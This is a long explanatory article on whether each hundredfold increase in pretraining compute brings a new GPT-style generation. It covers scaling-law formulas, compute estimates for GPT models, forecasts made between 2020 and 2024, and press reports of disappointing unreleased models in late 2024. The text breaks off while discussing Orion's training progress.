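# Does a hundred times more pretraining compute bring a new generation of AI? The rule and the large training runs that tested it

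## The rule that each generation takes a hundred times the compute

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. The best-known series is OpenAI's GPT, which reached GPT-2 in February 2019, GPT-3 in May 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Each whole-number version took roughly a hundred times as much computation to train as the one before, and could do things its predecessor could not. Many people drew the hundredfold rule from this pattern. They expected that another hundredfold increase in computation would bring a jump similar in size to the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

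In 2024 and 2025, several companies trained models with about ten times GPT-4's compute. Many observers found the results disappointing, and the press declared the end of scaling. Whether those models counted against the rule depends on what the rule implied for a tenfold increase and how reliable the numbers behind it were.

### Training, compute and loss

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across a very large body of text. It learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the network. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Post-training is everything the developer does to the model afterwards. It includes instruction tuning, where the model imitates examples of good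 answers, and reinforcement learning, where it gets a reward for outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly.

Epoch AI is a research organisation that keeps a database of the computation used to train AI models. According to its *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models until recently used about a hundred times as much computation for pretraining as for post-training. So for models up to GPT-4, the figure for pretraining alone is nearly the same as the figure for all of training.

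The unit is the FLOP: one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers, as Our World in Data defines it. Training compute is the total number of them. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out the usual way to count. Running one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the network to correct the parameters takes about four more. A model with $N$ parameters that trains on $D$ tokens therefore needs about

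$$C \approx 6ND$$

operations. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens of text the model has not seen, and it is measured in nats. A loss of 2 nats means that the model gave the correct token a probability of about 13.5% on (geometric) average. Kaplan and colleagues mainly meant loss when they wrote that "performance" improves smoothly with scale.

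### The estimates behind "a hundredfold"

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of an earlier model | Quality of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1 to 3 × 10²¹ | – | Amount of training text uncertain |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | roughly 100 to 300 × GPT-2 | Good: follows from known size and token count |
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 8 × GPT-3 | Epoch's lowest confidence label |
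| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 8 × GPT-3.5; 67 × GPT-3 | 90% interval 0.8 to 4.4 × 10²⁵ |

GPT-3 is the reference point for the rule. *GPT-4 Predictions*, an essay written before GPT-4's release, cites Epoch's dataset for GPT-3's training compute of 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, which agrees with the count above.

GPT-2's compute is much less certain, because estimates of its training text differ widely. A commenter on *GPT-4 Predictions* reports Epoch's guess that the model read 3 billion tokens a hundred times over. With 1.5 billion parameters, that comes to 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. The essay itself used a different source, which gives 15 billion tokens. One pass over those would take only 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the number of passes is unknown. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* equates a run of 10²⁷ FLOP with a million GPT-2 runs, which puts GPT-2 at 10²¹. By that figure, GPT-3 used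 about 310 times as much compute as GPT-2, compared with 116 times by Epoch's guess.

OpenAI has confirmed none of the numbers used to calculate GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI's database table *Compute-intensive models* lists a rough estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵. That interval would put GPT-4's compute at 26 to 140 times GPT-3's. The table also labels the entries for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 "Speculative", which Epoch's methods guide, *Estimation*, defines as correct to within a factor of about 31 either way. The label reflects the least certain of three entries (compute, parameters and dataset size), so GPT-4's narrower interval is the better guide to its compute. The table gives no such interval for GPT-3.5.

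*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, describes three ways to estimate GPT-4's training compute. The first multiplies the model's reported 280 billion active parameters by its reported 13 trillion training tokens, then by six, which gives about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The second uses reports that 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips ran for three months at a third of their peak speed, and it gives the same total. The third multiplies GPT-3's compute by a hundred, on the assumption that each GPT generation uses a hundred times more than the last. Because this third estimate assumes the hundredfold rule, it can't be used as evidence for the rule. The first two don't assume the rule, but both depend on leaks.

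So the pattern consists of two whole steps, one somewhere between 100 and 300 times the compute and the other probably near 67 times. The original GPT of 2018 adds at most one more. "A hundredfold" is a fair round number for these steps, but with so few of them, the pattern could as easily reflect how one company set its budgets as a natural regularity.

### A naming convention, a scaling law and a rule

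People who invoke the hundredfold rule often run together three claims that stand on very different evidence.

According to the naming convention, each whole version number of OpenAI's GPT models marks a hundredfold increase in training compute. Epoch AI describes this as the company's historical practice, and OpenAI staff put it in similar terms around the release of GPT-4.5 in 2025. The convention concerns only labels, so it could hold even if a hundredfold increase in compute did not improve the models. OpenAI can also drop it, as it did with GPT-5, which Epoch estimates took less compute than GPT-4.5.

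A scaling law is a fitted formula for loss. Kaplan and colleagues trained models across a wide range of sizes and found that loss falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.050, provided that model size and data grow together suitably. A hundredfold increase in compute then multiplies loss by 100^−0.05, or about 0.79. The trends held over several factors of ten without visible deviation, but Kaplan and colleagues expected them to flatten eventually because loss cannot reach zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep-learning theory, describes such laws as local empirical models whose slope can differ between settings, and adds that with exponents this small, large increases in compute produce modest reductions in loss.

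The hundredfold rule itself is about ability. It holds that each further hundredfold increase in pretraining compute brings a jump that users would recognise as similar to the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. There is no fitted formula for this. The multiple of a hundred comes from the naming convention, and the rule seems regular because of the scaling law, but neither supplies the rule's further assumption that equal multiples of compute bring equal jumps in what a model can do.

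### What the Chinchilla formula predicts

The scaling law that most later work uses comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted their final losses to

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $E$ is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. The term $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the penalty for training on a finite number of tokens. Together, these penalties make up the reducible loss, the only part that more compute can lower.

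A developer with a fixed budget $C \approx 6ND$ has to split it between a bigger model and more text. Minimising $L$ under that constraint gives

$$N \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad D \propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

Put these back into the formula and both penalties shrink at the same rate, so that

$$L - E \;\propto\; C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

The paper prints $\alpha$ = 0.34 and $\beta$ = 0.28. The exponent is then 0.34 × 0.28 ÷ 0.62, or about 0.15. Ten times the compute leaves 10 to the power of −0.154 of the reducible loss, which is 70%: a cut of 30%. A hundred times leaves 49%, so a hundredfold roughly halves it. (The figure of 0.15 looks three times steeper than Kaplan and colleagues' 0.050 mainly because their law has no floor $E$ and so describes the whole loss.)

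Later fits have changed the exponents a little. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours and positions of dots in one of the original paper's figures, and fitted the formula again. The published values fit the recovered data badly, partly because of rounding. The value of $\beta$ in the paper's source files is 0.2849, and rounding it to 0.28 inflates the data penalty by about 13% at a typical dataset size. The rest of the mismatch arose because the fitting routine had stopped before it reached the best values, as the original authors confirmed. The refit gives $\alpha$ = 0.3478 and $\beta$ = 0.3658, each with a standard error of about 0.02. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) had already fitted the formula to a different body of text, C4, with the two exponents held equal, and got 0.353 for both.

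| Fit | α | β | Exponent on compute | Reducible loss left after 10× | After 100× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.154 | 70% | 49% |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 0.155 | 70% | 49% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 0.178 | 66% | 44% |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.353 | 0.353 | 0.176 | 67% | 44% |

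The correction slightly increases the cut expected from a hundred times more compute, from 51% to 56%. It matters far more for how to split a compute budget between parameters and training tokens. At large scale the original fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20 for Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that gave the law its name. The refit gives about 20, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the practical advice on splitting a budget holds under a range of changes to the analysis.

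The floor, $E$, is harder to estimate because nobody observes it directly, so "half the reducible loss" is less certain than it sounds. The original fit's estimate is 1.69 nats, and the refit's is 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. That difference of 0.13 nats is larger than the whole reducible loss the refit gives for an optimally balanced model at GPT-4's estimated compute, which is 0.08 nats.

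The formula also has to be extrapolated a long way to reach GPT-4. In the experiments where Hoffmann and colleagues varied model size at fixed compute budgets, the largest budget was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 7,000 times less than GPT-4 used. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula on runs that used less compute and checked it on runs that used more. The formula described the whole dataset well when fitted to all the runs, but its predictions for held-out runs got worse as the gap in compute widened. Loss figures at the scale of GPT-4 and beyond therefore illustrate the formula's shape and are not measurements of OpenAI's models.

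### Why ten times the compute is half a generation

Under the rule, progress grows with the logarithm of compute, so a tenfold increase brings half a generation and a second tenfold increase completes it. The version numbers fit this fairly well. By estimate, GPT-3.5 used about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, and GPT-4 about eight times as much as GPT-3.5.

Loss behaves in nearly the same way. A tenfold increase in compute leaves 70% of the reducible loss, and a second tenfold increase leaves 70% of that, or 49%. The first increase brings a little more than half the benefit, 30 of the 51 percentage points. The improvement from a model with ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute should therefore have been compared with the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, or from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. It was reasonable to expect the full improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 only from a run ten times larger still.

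Because GPT-4's training compute is uncertain, so is the fraction of a generation that a later run covers. A run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP is ten times the central estimate for GPT-4. If GPT-4 took 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the run used 24 times GPT-4's compute and covers about 0.7 of a generation. If GPT-4 took 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the run used less than five times as much and covers a third of a generation.

The supply of chips also allowed only half-steps. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a hundredfold increase every two years would require companies to expand capacity tenfold each year, which he thought unrealistic. A hundredfold increase every three years, which requires about fivefold growth a year, might be feasible. Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1 times a year, and at that pace a hundredfold increase takes 3.3 years. Two years after GPT-4, a model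 on that trend would have used about 17 times as much training compute as GPT-4.

### From loss to usefulness

The Chinchilla formula estimates a model's average error, or loss, in predicting text from its number of parameters and training tokens. It has no term for tasks, users or prices. The predicted loss falls only slightly with each hundredfold increase in compute. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, an optimally balanced model has a predicted loss of 2.01 nats at a hundredth of GPT-4's compute, 1.90 at GPT-4's compute and 1.85 at a hundred times GPT-4's compute. These losses correspond to average probabilities of 13.5%, 15.0% and 15.7% on the correct next token.

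The first of those steps corresponds, very roughly, to the move from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which few people would guess from a fall of 0.11 nats. The smaller second step, 0.05 nats, therefore doesn't prove that the next move will be small. An average over all tokens mixes easy predictions, such as the end of a common phrase, with hard ones, such as the last line of a proof. A small fall in the average could come from a large improvement on the few tokens where reasoning matters, or from slightly better guesses about spelling. But the formula does give some reason to doubt the rule. The second hundredfold increase in compute brings less than half the fall of the first, and each later fall shrinks in the same proportion. For every generation to feel like an equal jump, each nat has to be worth more than twice as much to users as it was a generation earlier. That may be true, but showing it would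 take evidence from outside the scaling law.

Benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do, provide some of that evidence, but they have limits. Epoch AI finds that compute predicts scores fairly well within a family of models that share data and training methods. When data or methods differ, scores and compute still correlate, but less closely. Epoch fits the relation with S-shaped curves, so multiplying compute by the same factor adds many points in the middle of a test's range and very few near the top or bottom. The same underlying gain can therefore look like a leap in one generation and a stall in the next when both are measured on the same test.

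The GPT models were never a single family in this sense, since OpenAI changed more than the compute between versions. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, classes it as far too large for its training text by the Chinchilla standard. According to the formula, a better-balanced model could have matched GPT-3's predicted loss with 1.6 to 2.4 times less compute, depending on the constants used. Hoffmann and colleagues showed the effect directly with Chinchilla, which used the same training compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but had a quarter of the parameters and four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than seven points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

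Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that switching to Chinchilla's proportions was equivalent to using about 3.7 times as much compute by 2023, and that the advantage grows with scale. They caution that for many models only the developer knows which recipe it used. Post-training also changed. The scaling law does not cover it, because the law describes base models, and OpenAI tuned GPT-4 to answer questions before releasing it to the public. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* notes that doubling compute has not always brought the same improvement in capabilities.

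The hundredfold rule uses the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 as its yardstick. That jump came from about 67 times more compute, better use of that compute, and more post-training. A forecaster who credits all of it to compute will expect too much from a run that scales up pretraining and changes little else.

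## What forecasters predicted with the rule, 2020 to mid-2024

Between 2020 and mid-2024, several writers used the pattern in the GPT models to make forecasts, but they forecast different things. Some extrapolated loss without predicting abilities. Others counted better algorithms and post-training along with compute, and still others asked mainly whether much larger runs would be physically possible. A run with ten times GPT-4's compute therefore tests some of these forecasts much better than others.

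### A hundred to a thousand times GPT-3

*The scaling hypothesis* (Branwen, 2020), a pseudonymous essay dated 28 May 2020, the day the GPT-3 paper appeared, was the earliest detailed forecast. Branwen argued that neural networks grow more intelligent as they get more compute and data, without any new design. He had expected the gains to tail off by about 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 was well past that size and still followed the same curve as smaller models, so he thought the next step should be 100 to 1,000 times larger.

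For the size of the gain, *The Scaling Hypothesis* relies on a formula from the GPT-3 paper,

$$L = 2.57 \times C^{-0.048}$$

where $C$ is compute in petaflop/s-days (8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each). GPT-3 used 3,640 of these, which gives a loss of 1.73. A thousand times more compute gives 1.24, a fall of 28%.

Branwen compared this with the previous step, in which he thought GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss from 3.3. That comparison mixes units. The 3.3 is in bits, because he took the base-2 logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity (another way of expressing loss), which was about 10. The formula uses nats, as Kaplan and colleagues did, and GPT-2's loss in nats was about 2.3. GPT-3 had therefore cut the loss by about a quarter, and the forecast step was roughly as large as the previous one rather than much smaller.

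Branwen expected models to gain new abilities as their loss fell, because they learn easy regularities first, such as letter frequencies, spelling and common word pairs, and reasoning and knowledge of the world last. If a model went from guessing pronouns at random to always choosing the right one for a person named earlier, its average error would fall by less than 0.02 bits per character, but any reader would notice the difference. He estimated human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and thought the gap of more than 0.4 bits between models and people contained most of what we call understanding.

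This is a reason to expect some new capability from each further reduction, but not a way to predict which one. In a question-and-answer passage he wrote himself, Branwen asked which capabilities the next 30% would bring and answered, "I don't know", adding that he knew of nobody who did. In a note from December 2020, he wrote that almost no researcher would go on record about what models with one, ten or a hundred trillion parameters would be able to do. He did make one fairly specific guess, that models would solve many benchmarks like WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, by the time they reached ten trillion parameters.

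He also estimated how much more compute a model would need to predict text as well as a person. If GPT-3 made twice the error of a person, closing the gap would take 2.2 million times its compute, or a little over three generations. He called this an irresponsible extrapolation, and the factor of two was a guess from patchy benchmark data. A bend in the loss curve within the next thousandfold increase in compute would have counted against his forecast, but he set no comparable test for abilities.

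Two other essays written after GPT-3 considered another hundredfold increase in compute. *Are we in an AI overhang?* put the cost of GPT-3's training compute at about $5 million and argued that Google, Amazon or Microsoft could plausibly spend $1 billion or more on the next increase. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* extended GPT-3's benchmark trends and was more cautious, judging that a model trained with a hundred times more compute was unlikely to beat many of the tests.

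In May 2022, Branwen wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the curves had not bent. But because of the Chinchilla results, he predicted that parameter counts would stop growing for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. He expected models of similar size, trained on more text, to show new capabilities, but again did not say which. He also acknowledged that scaling might "finally disappoint" over the next two years.

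### From version numbers to effective compute

By the end of 2023, forecasters were using GPT version numbers to measure future compute. *Will scaling work?*, an essay the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel published on 26 December, is a debate between two invented characters, Believer and Skeptic. Believer describes the move from GPT-3 to GPT-4 as "just a 100x scaleup" and calls a model with 10,000 times GPT-4's compute "GPT-6 level". A model with a hundred million times GPT-4's compute would be GPT-8. This is almost exactly the hundredfold rule, though Believer also expects better algorithms and hardware to add a great deal.

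Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, included those additions in the count. *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first essay in his June 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, measures progress in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gains in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.) If a new method reaches the same performance with a tenth of the compute, a run that uses it has ten times the effective compute of a run that uses the old method and the same physical compute.

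Aschenbrenner separately treats a third source of progress, which he calls "unhobbling": changes that let a model use abilities it already has. Examples are reinforcement learning from human ratings, step-by-step reasoning and access to tools. The table gives his estimates in powers of ten, so 2 means a hundredfold.

| Source of progress | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
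| Physical compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 very likely, 3 plausible |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute in total | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess 5 |
| Unhobbling (not counted in the total) | From base model to chatbot | From chatbot to agent |

From these totals Aschenbrenner expected another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a bright high-school student, and thought the next jump would probably produce models that outperform people with doctorates. He wrote that it was "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. His best guess of five factors of ten is higher than his trend lines give. Half a factor of ten a year from compute and the same from algorithms add up to four factors of ten over four years. The fifth would have to come from somewhere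 else, such as a training cluster costing more than $100 billion, which he considered plausible, or an unusually large algorithmic advance.

A model's increase in physical compute can be quite different from its increase in effective compute. Suppose a developer trains a model two years after GPT-4 with ten times its physical pretraining compute. Under the hundredfold rule, that increase is half a generation. At Aschenbrenner's rate, two years of algorithmic progress add another factor of ten, so the model has a hundred times GPT-4's effective compute.

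The new model's two factors of ten make a full generation only if a generation still means a hundredfold increase. By Aschenbrenner's estimates, effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 factors of ten over the two generations from GPT-2 to GPT-4, an average of 2.25 to 3 per generation. By that measure, the new model's increase covers about 0.7 to 0.9 of a generation.

Effective compute is closer to what users care about, since developers improve their methods between versions, but it is harder to check. The trend of half an order of magnitude a year came from published research on image recognition and language modelling, and Aschenbrenner acknowledged that leading laboratories no longer published their efficiency gains. If a large model disappoints, an outsider can't easily tell whether more effective compute has stopped improving ability or the developer had less of it than the trend implied.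 Gundlach and colleagues also found that the benefit of Chinchilla's proportions grows with scale, so a single yearly multiplier will not fit runs of every size.

Unhobbling makes the forecast depend even less on pretraining. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that a GPT-4 base model completed 5% of its agent tasks. With the post-training it had at release, the same model completed 20%, and better post-training, tools and supporting software raised that to nearly 40%. Aschenbrenner also suggested that models might learn to spend far more computation on each problem. In the board game Hex, about 16 times more computation during play had matched ten times more in training. He reasoned that if something similar held for language models, ten thousand times more computation per answer might be equivalent to a thousand times more pretraining, or roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

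### Whether the runs could happen

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* addressed the narrower question of whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times GPT-4's estimated compute, about the same as the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

| Constraint | Largest feasible run by 2030 (FLOP) |
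|---|---|
| Electric power, with training spread over several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Supply of AI chips | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays in moving signals within and between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

Epoch AI's forecast about ability was much more tentative than its forecast about hardware. It wrote that if developers pursued runs of this size, "we might see" advances as drastic as those between GPT-2 and GPT-4. The hardware would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and Epoch AI left open whether anyone would pay. It named some results that could persuade investors to keep spending, including a model such as GPT-5 earning more than $20 billion in its first year, and systems that could operate a web browser and work independently in the background. A model might achieve these results through post-training, without showing much about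 pretraining.

Laboratory executives spoke in broader terms. In 2019 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had said of neural networks, "Give it the compute, give it the data, and it will do amazing things." Greg Brockman, another OpenAI co-founder, recalled that the team working on the company's video-game project kept expecting progress to stall, but it never seemed to. Branwen quoted both remarks as signs of the conviction that set OpenAI apart from its rivals. In 2023 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told Patel that a shortage of data would probably "not be a blocker", but declined to explain why. Spending plans suggested similar confidence. Epoch AI cited reports that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a data centre for 2028 that could cost as much as $100 billion.

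These remarks and plans show that people with inside knowledge expected larger models to be worth building. But they didn't predict that a specific multiple of compute would bring a specific ability by a specific date, so a single model could hardly prove them wrong. The speakers also had a commercial interest in continued investment, as Patel's Skeptic points out.

### Doubts before the test

Patel discusses the doubt about data at greatest length. Skeptic estimates that a model able to write a scientific paper would need about 10³⁵ FLOP, a billion times more than the largest models of 2023. Under Chinchilla's proportions, text has to grow roughly with the square root of compute, and Skeptic puts the shortfall at 100,000 times the available data. Developers might fill it with synthetic data, which is text generated by models, but Skeptic sees no public evidence that this works at scale.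 Believer answers that other laboratories had only just built models good enough to try it.

Aschenbrenner also took the problem seriously. Meta had trained Llama 3, its openly released model, on more than 15 trillion tokens, while Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, had only 30 trillion left after one simple removal of duplicates. He thought laboratories would find a way round the limit, but wrote that without something new, progress would plateau despite the investment. Epoch's higher estimate for 2030 counts the whole indexed web, along with images and video, and allows for repeated use of the same data. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how useful the extra material would be, which token counts don't measure.

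Skeptic also questions whether scaling had worked so far. Google's Gemini Ultra was estimated to have used almost five times GPT-4's compute, but it scored about the same on standard tests. Under the hundredfold rule, five times the compute is only about a third of a generation, and both models were already near the top on tests such as MMLU, which left little room for a visible gain. Believer suggests instead that Google's algorithms had not caught up with OpenAI's. This may well have been true, but a defender of scaling could say the same of almost any disappointing model from a different laboratory. That explanation would be harder to give if both models came from OpenAI.

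Patel himself gave a 70% chance that scaling, with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to AGI by 2040, and a 30% chance that Skeptic was right and language models would not lead to AGI.

Others argued in 2024 that larger models would be better but that training runs would grow much more slowly after GPT-5. GPT-4's training had drawn perhaps 15 to 25 megawatts. A successor with ten times as many chips might need 250, already more than a typical large data centre could supply, and another tenfold increase would require gigawatt-scale sites, which did not exist. One proponent gave this slowdown only a 33% chance, partly because developers might divide a run among several data centres. Epoch AI thought Google had probably already done so for Gemini Ultra. It also expected more efficient chips, lower-precision arithmetic and longer runs to cut the power needed for a given amount of training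 by a factor of 24. Even so, its run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would draw about 6 gigawatts, and it still expected power to limit training runs before any other constraint did.

### What a tenfold run could test

| Forecast | Physical compute forecast | Ability and date | Where a run at ten times GPT-4 falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branwen | 100 to 1,000 × GPT-3 | Lower loss; almost no abilities named; no date | About 670 × GPT-3 |
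| Patel's Believer | 10,000 × GPT-4 | "GPT-6 level"; no date | One of four factors of ten |
| Aschenbrenner | 100 to 1,000 × GPT-4, plus better algorithms | Work of an AI researcher by 2027 | One of two or three physical factors of ten |
| Epoch AI | 10,000 × GPT-4 | Possibly another jump like GPT-2 to GPT-4, by 2030 | One of four factors of ten |

A tenfold run tests Branwen's loss forecast more directly than the others, because such a run lies well inside his range. His formula gives the larger model a loss about 10% below GPT-4's, which a developer could check on held-out text but users of the finished chatbot could not. If users found its answers only slightly better, that would be evidence against the idea that the last reductions in loss are the most valuable, but not against the loss curve.

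Aschenbrenner expected five tenfold increases in effective compute. A run in 2025 would cover about two of them if the developer had kept up with the trend in algorithms. He also expected models to beat GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, "in the next generation or two". In 2024 the best model scored about 60% on it and specialists about 80%. If a half-step missed the specialists' score, his forecast could still come true with a later model. If a model passed that score after heavy post-training, the result would support his broad forecast but would not show how much the extra pretraining had contributed.

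Epoch's claim that much larger runs were feasible did not depend on how good the next model was, but a weak result could still prevent those runs by making investors less willing to fund them. One tenfold run could make either Believer's or Skeptic's position more plausible, but it would leave three of the four tenfold increases to GPT-6 untried. To isolate the effect of compute for even the first increase, a developer would have to train two base models with the same methods, one with GPT-4's compute and one with ten times as much, and publish the comparison.

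## Press reports of disappointing unreleased models, late 2024

No developer published such a comparison. The first public evidence about larger models came from employees who talked to journalists in November and December 2024. They described three unreleased models: OpenAI's Orion, a new version of Google's Gemini, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus.

In March 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he expected GPT-5 to improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, according to Fortune (2024). Under the hundredfold rule, a full generation should bring a jump in ability of that size. Many people took Orion for GPT-5, but OpenAI eventually released it as GPT-4.5. Under the company's naming convention, that means about ten times GPT-4's compute, or half a generation.

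### The reports and their sources

The Information, a technology news site, published the first of these reports on 9 November, and Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* quotes its main passages. Two days later, Reuters published *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024). Bloomberg covered all three companies on 13 November, in an article that NDTV republished. On 20 December, the Wall Street Journal described the history of OpenAI's training runs, and *OpenAI GPT-5 is costing $500 Million per training run and still failing* (Griffin, 2025) reproduced the article with light changes.

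| Outlet | Subject | Anonymous sources | Named speakers and public records |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Information | Orion | OpenAI employees, some of whom had used or tested it | – |
| Reuters | Large models in general | Three people familiar with private matters | Ilya Sutskever, interviewed |
| Bloomberg | Orion, Gemini, Claude 3.5 Opus | Two people on Orion, three on Gemini, two on Opus | Changes to Anthropic's website; company statements |
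| Wall Street Journal | Orion | People close to the project | Sutskever, speaking at a conference |

Reuters, Bloomberg and the Journal printed no benchmark score, loss figure or internal document for any of the three models. Their anonymous sources may well have known the facts, but readers could not tell which tests the sources meant or whether the outlets had talked to the same people. The four articles may therefore contain fewer than four independent accounts.

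### Orion

OpenAI employees told The Information that Orion was better than earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some researchers thought it was not reliably better than its predecessor at certain tasks. One employee said it was better at language but might not be better at coding.

Bloomberg's two sources also said that in late summer Orion did badly on programming questions that had not appeared in its training. Overall, they said, it did not look like as big an advance on OpenAI's existing models as GPT-4 had been on GPT-3.5.

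The Information's sources compared Orion's improvement with that of a whole generation, so their main finding is roughly what the rule predicts for a tenfold run. Bloomberg's sources made a fairer comparison, with a step of about half a generation, so their version is evidence against the rule.

This evidence is weaker than it seems, however, because OpenAI's "existing models" had improved since March 2023. By November 2024 they included GPT-4o, a cheaper successor to GPT-4, and a preview of o1, the company's first reasoning model. These improvements had little to do with the size of pretraining runs. The tests also came early in Orion's development. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI finished the model's initial training in September and was still post-training it in November. METR's experiments with GPT-4 show that post-training can change a model substantially.

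In the Journal's account, as Griffin reproduced it, the trouble began in mid-2023, when OpenAI started a run called Arrakis to test a new design for Orion. The run went so slowly that a larger one would have taken a very long time and cost too much. Researchers adjusted the design, looked for better data and made a few smaller trial runs. In May 2024 they started another large run, which they expected to last until November. They discovered only after it began that the training data was less varied than they had thought. The small runs had not revealed the problem, and OpenAI had already spent too much to start again, so researchers searched for more varied text to add while training continued. The Journal could not establish whether this worked.

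An earlier report describes Arrakis differently. In *OpenAI Dropped Work on New 'Arrakis' AI Model in Rare Setback*, Victor and Holmes wrote for The Information that engineers had begun the model in late 2022 to make ChatGPT cheaper to run, and that OpenAI had scrapped its launch by mid-2023. Both accounts date the project's failure to about the same time. But if Arrakis was mainly an attempt at efficiency, its failure is weak evidence about whether larger models keep improving, and only the May 2024 run is relevant to the rule.

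The Journal also estimated, based on public and private estimates, that a six-month run could cost about $500 million in computing alone. Altman had said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. The Journal's sources said that Orion at best outperformed OpenAI's existing models, but not by enough to justify the cost of keeping it running.

### Gemini and Claude 3.5 Opus

Less is known about the other two models. Three people told Bloomberg that the next version of Gemini was falling short of Google's internal expectations. The Verge had reported the same of Gemini 2.0, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*. Outsiders don't know Google's targets or how much compute the model used, so they can't use these reports as evidence about the effect of a given multiple of compute.

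Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, its largest model, in March 2024 and announced on its website that Claude 3.5 Opus would arrive later that year. By October that wording had disappeared from some pages, as the independent researcher Simon Willison and others noticed. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that this was a marketing decision to show only available models. One of Bloomberg's anonymous sources gave another reason, saying that the finished model did better than the old one on evaluations, but by less than it should have, given its size and the cost of building and running it.

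### Matching GPT-4 after a fifth of the training

Orion's early progress appeared to support both optimists and pessimists. Dataconomy (2024) wrote that Orion had reached GPT-4's level after only 20% of its training, and concluded that the other 80% was unlikely to add much. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Orion reached that level after one-quarter of its training.

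Suppose that the full run used ten times GPT-4's compute. Each token takes about the same amount of computation, so a fifth of the run uses twice GPT-4's compute, and a quarter uses 2.5 times GPT-4's compute. Matching GPT-4 at either point would therefore not be a great achievement, but the Chinchilla formula shows that it would not be a sign of failure.

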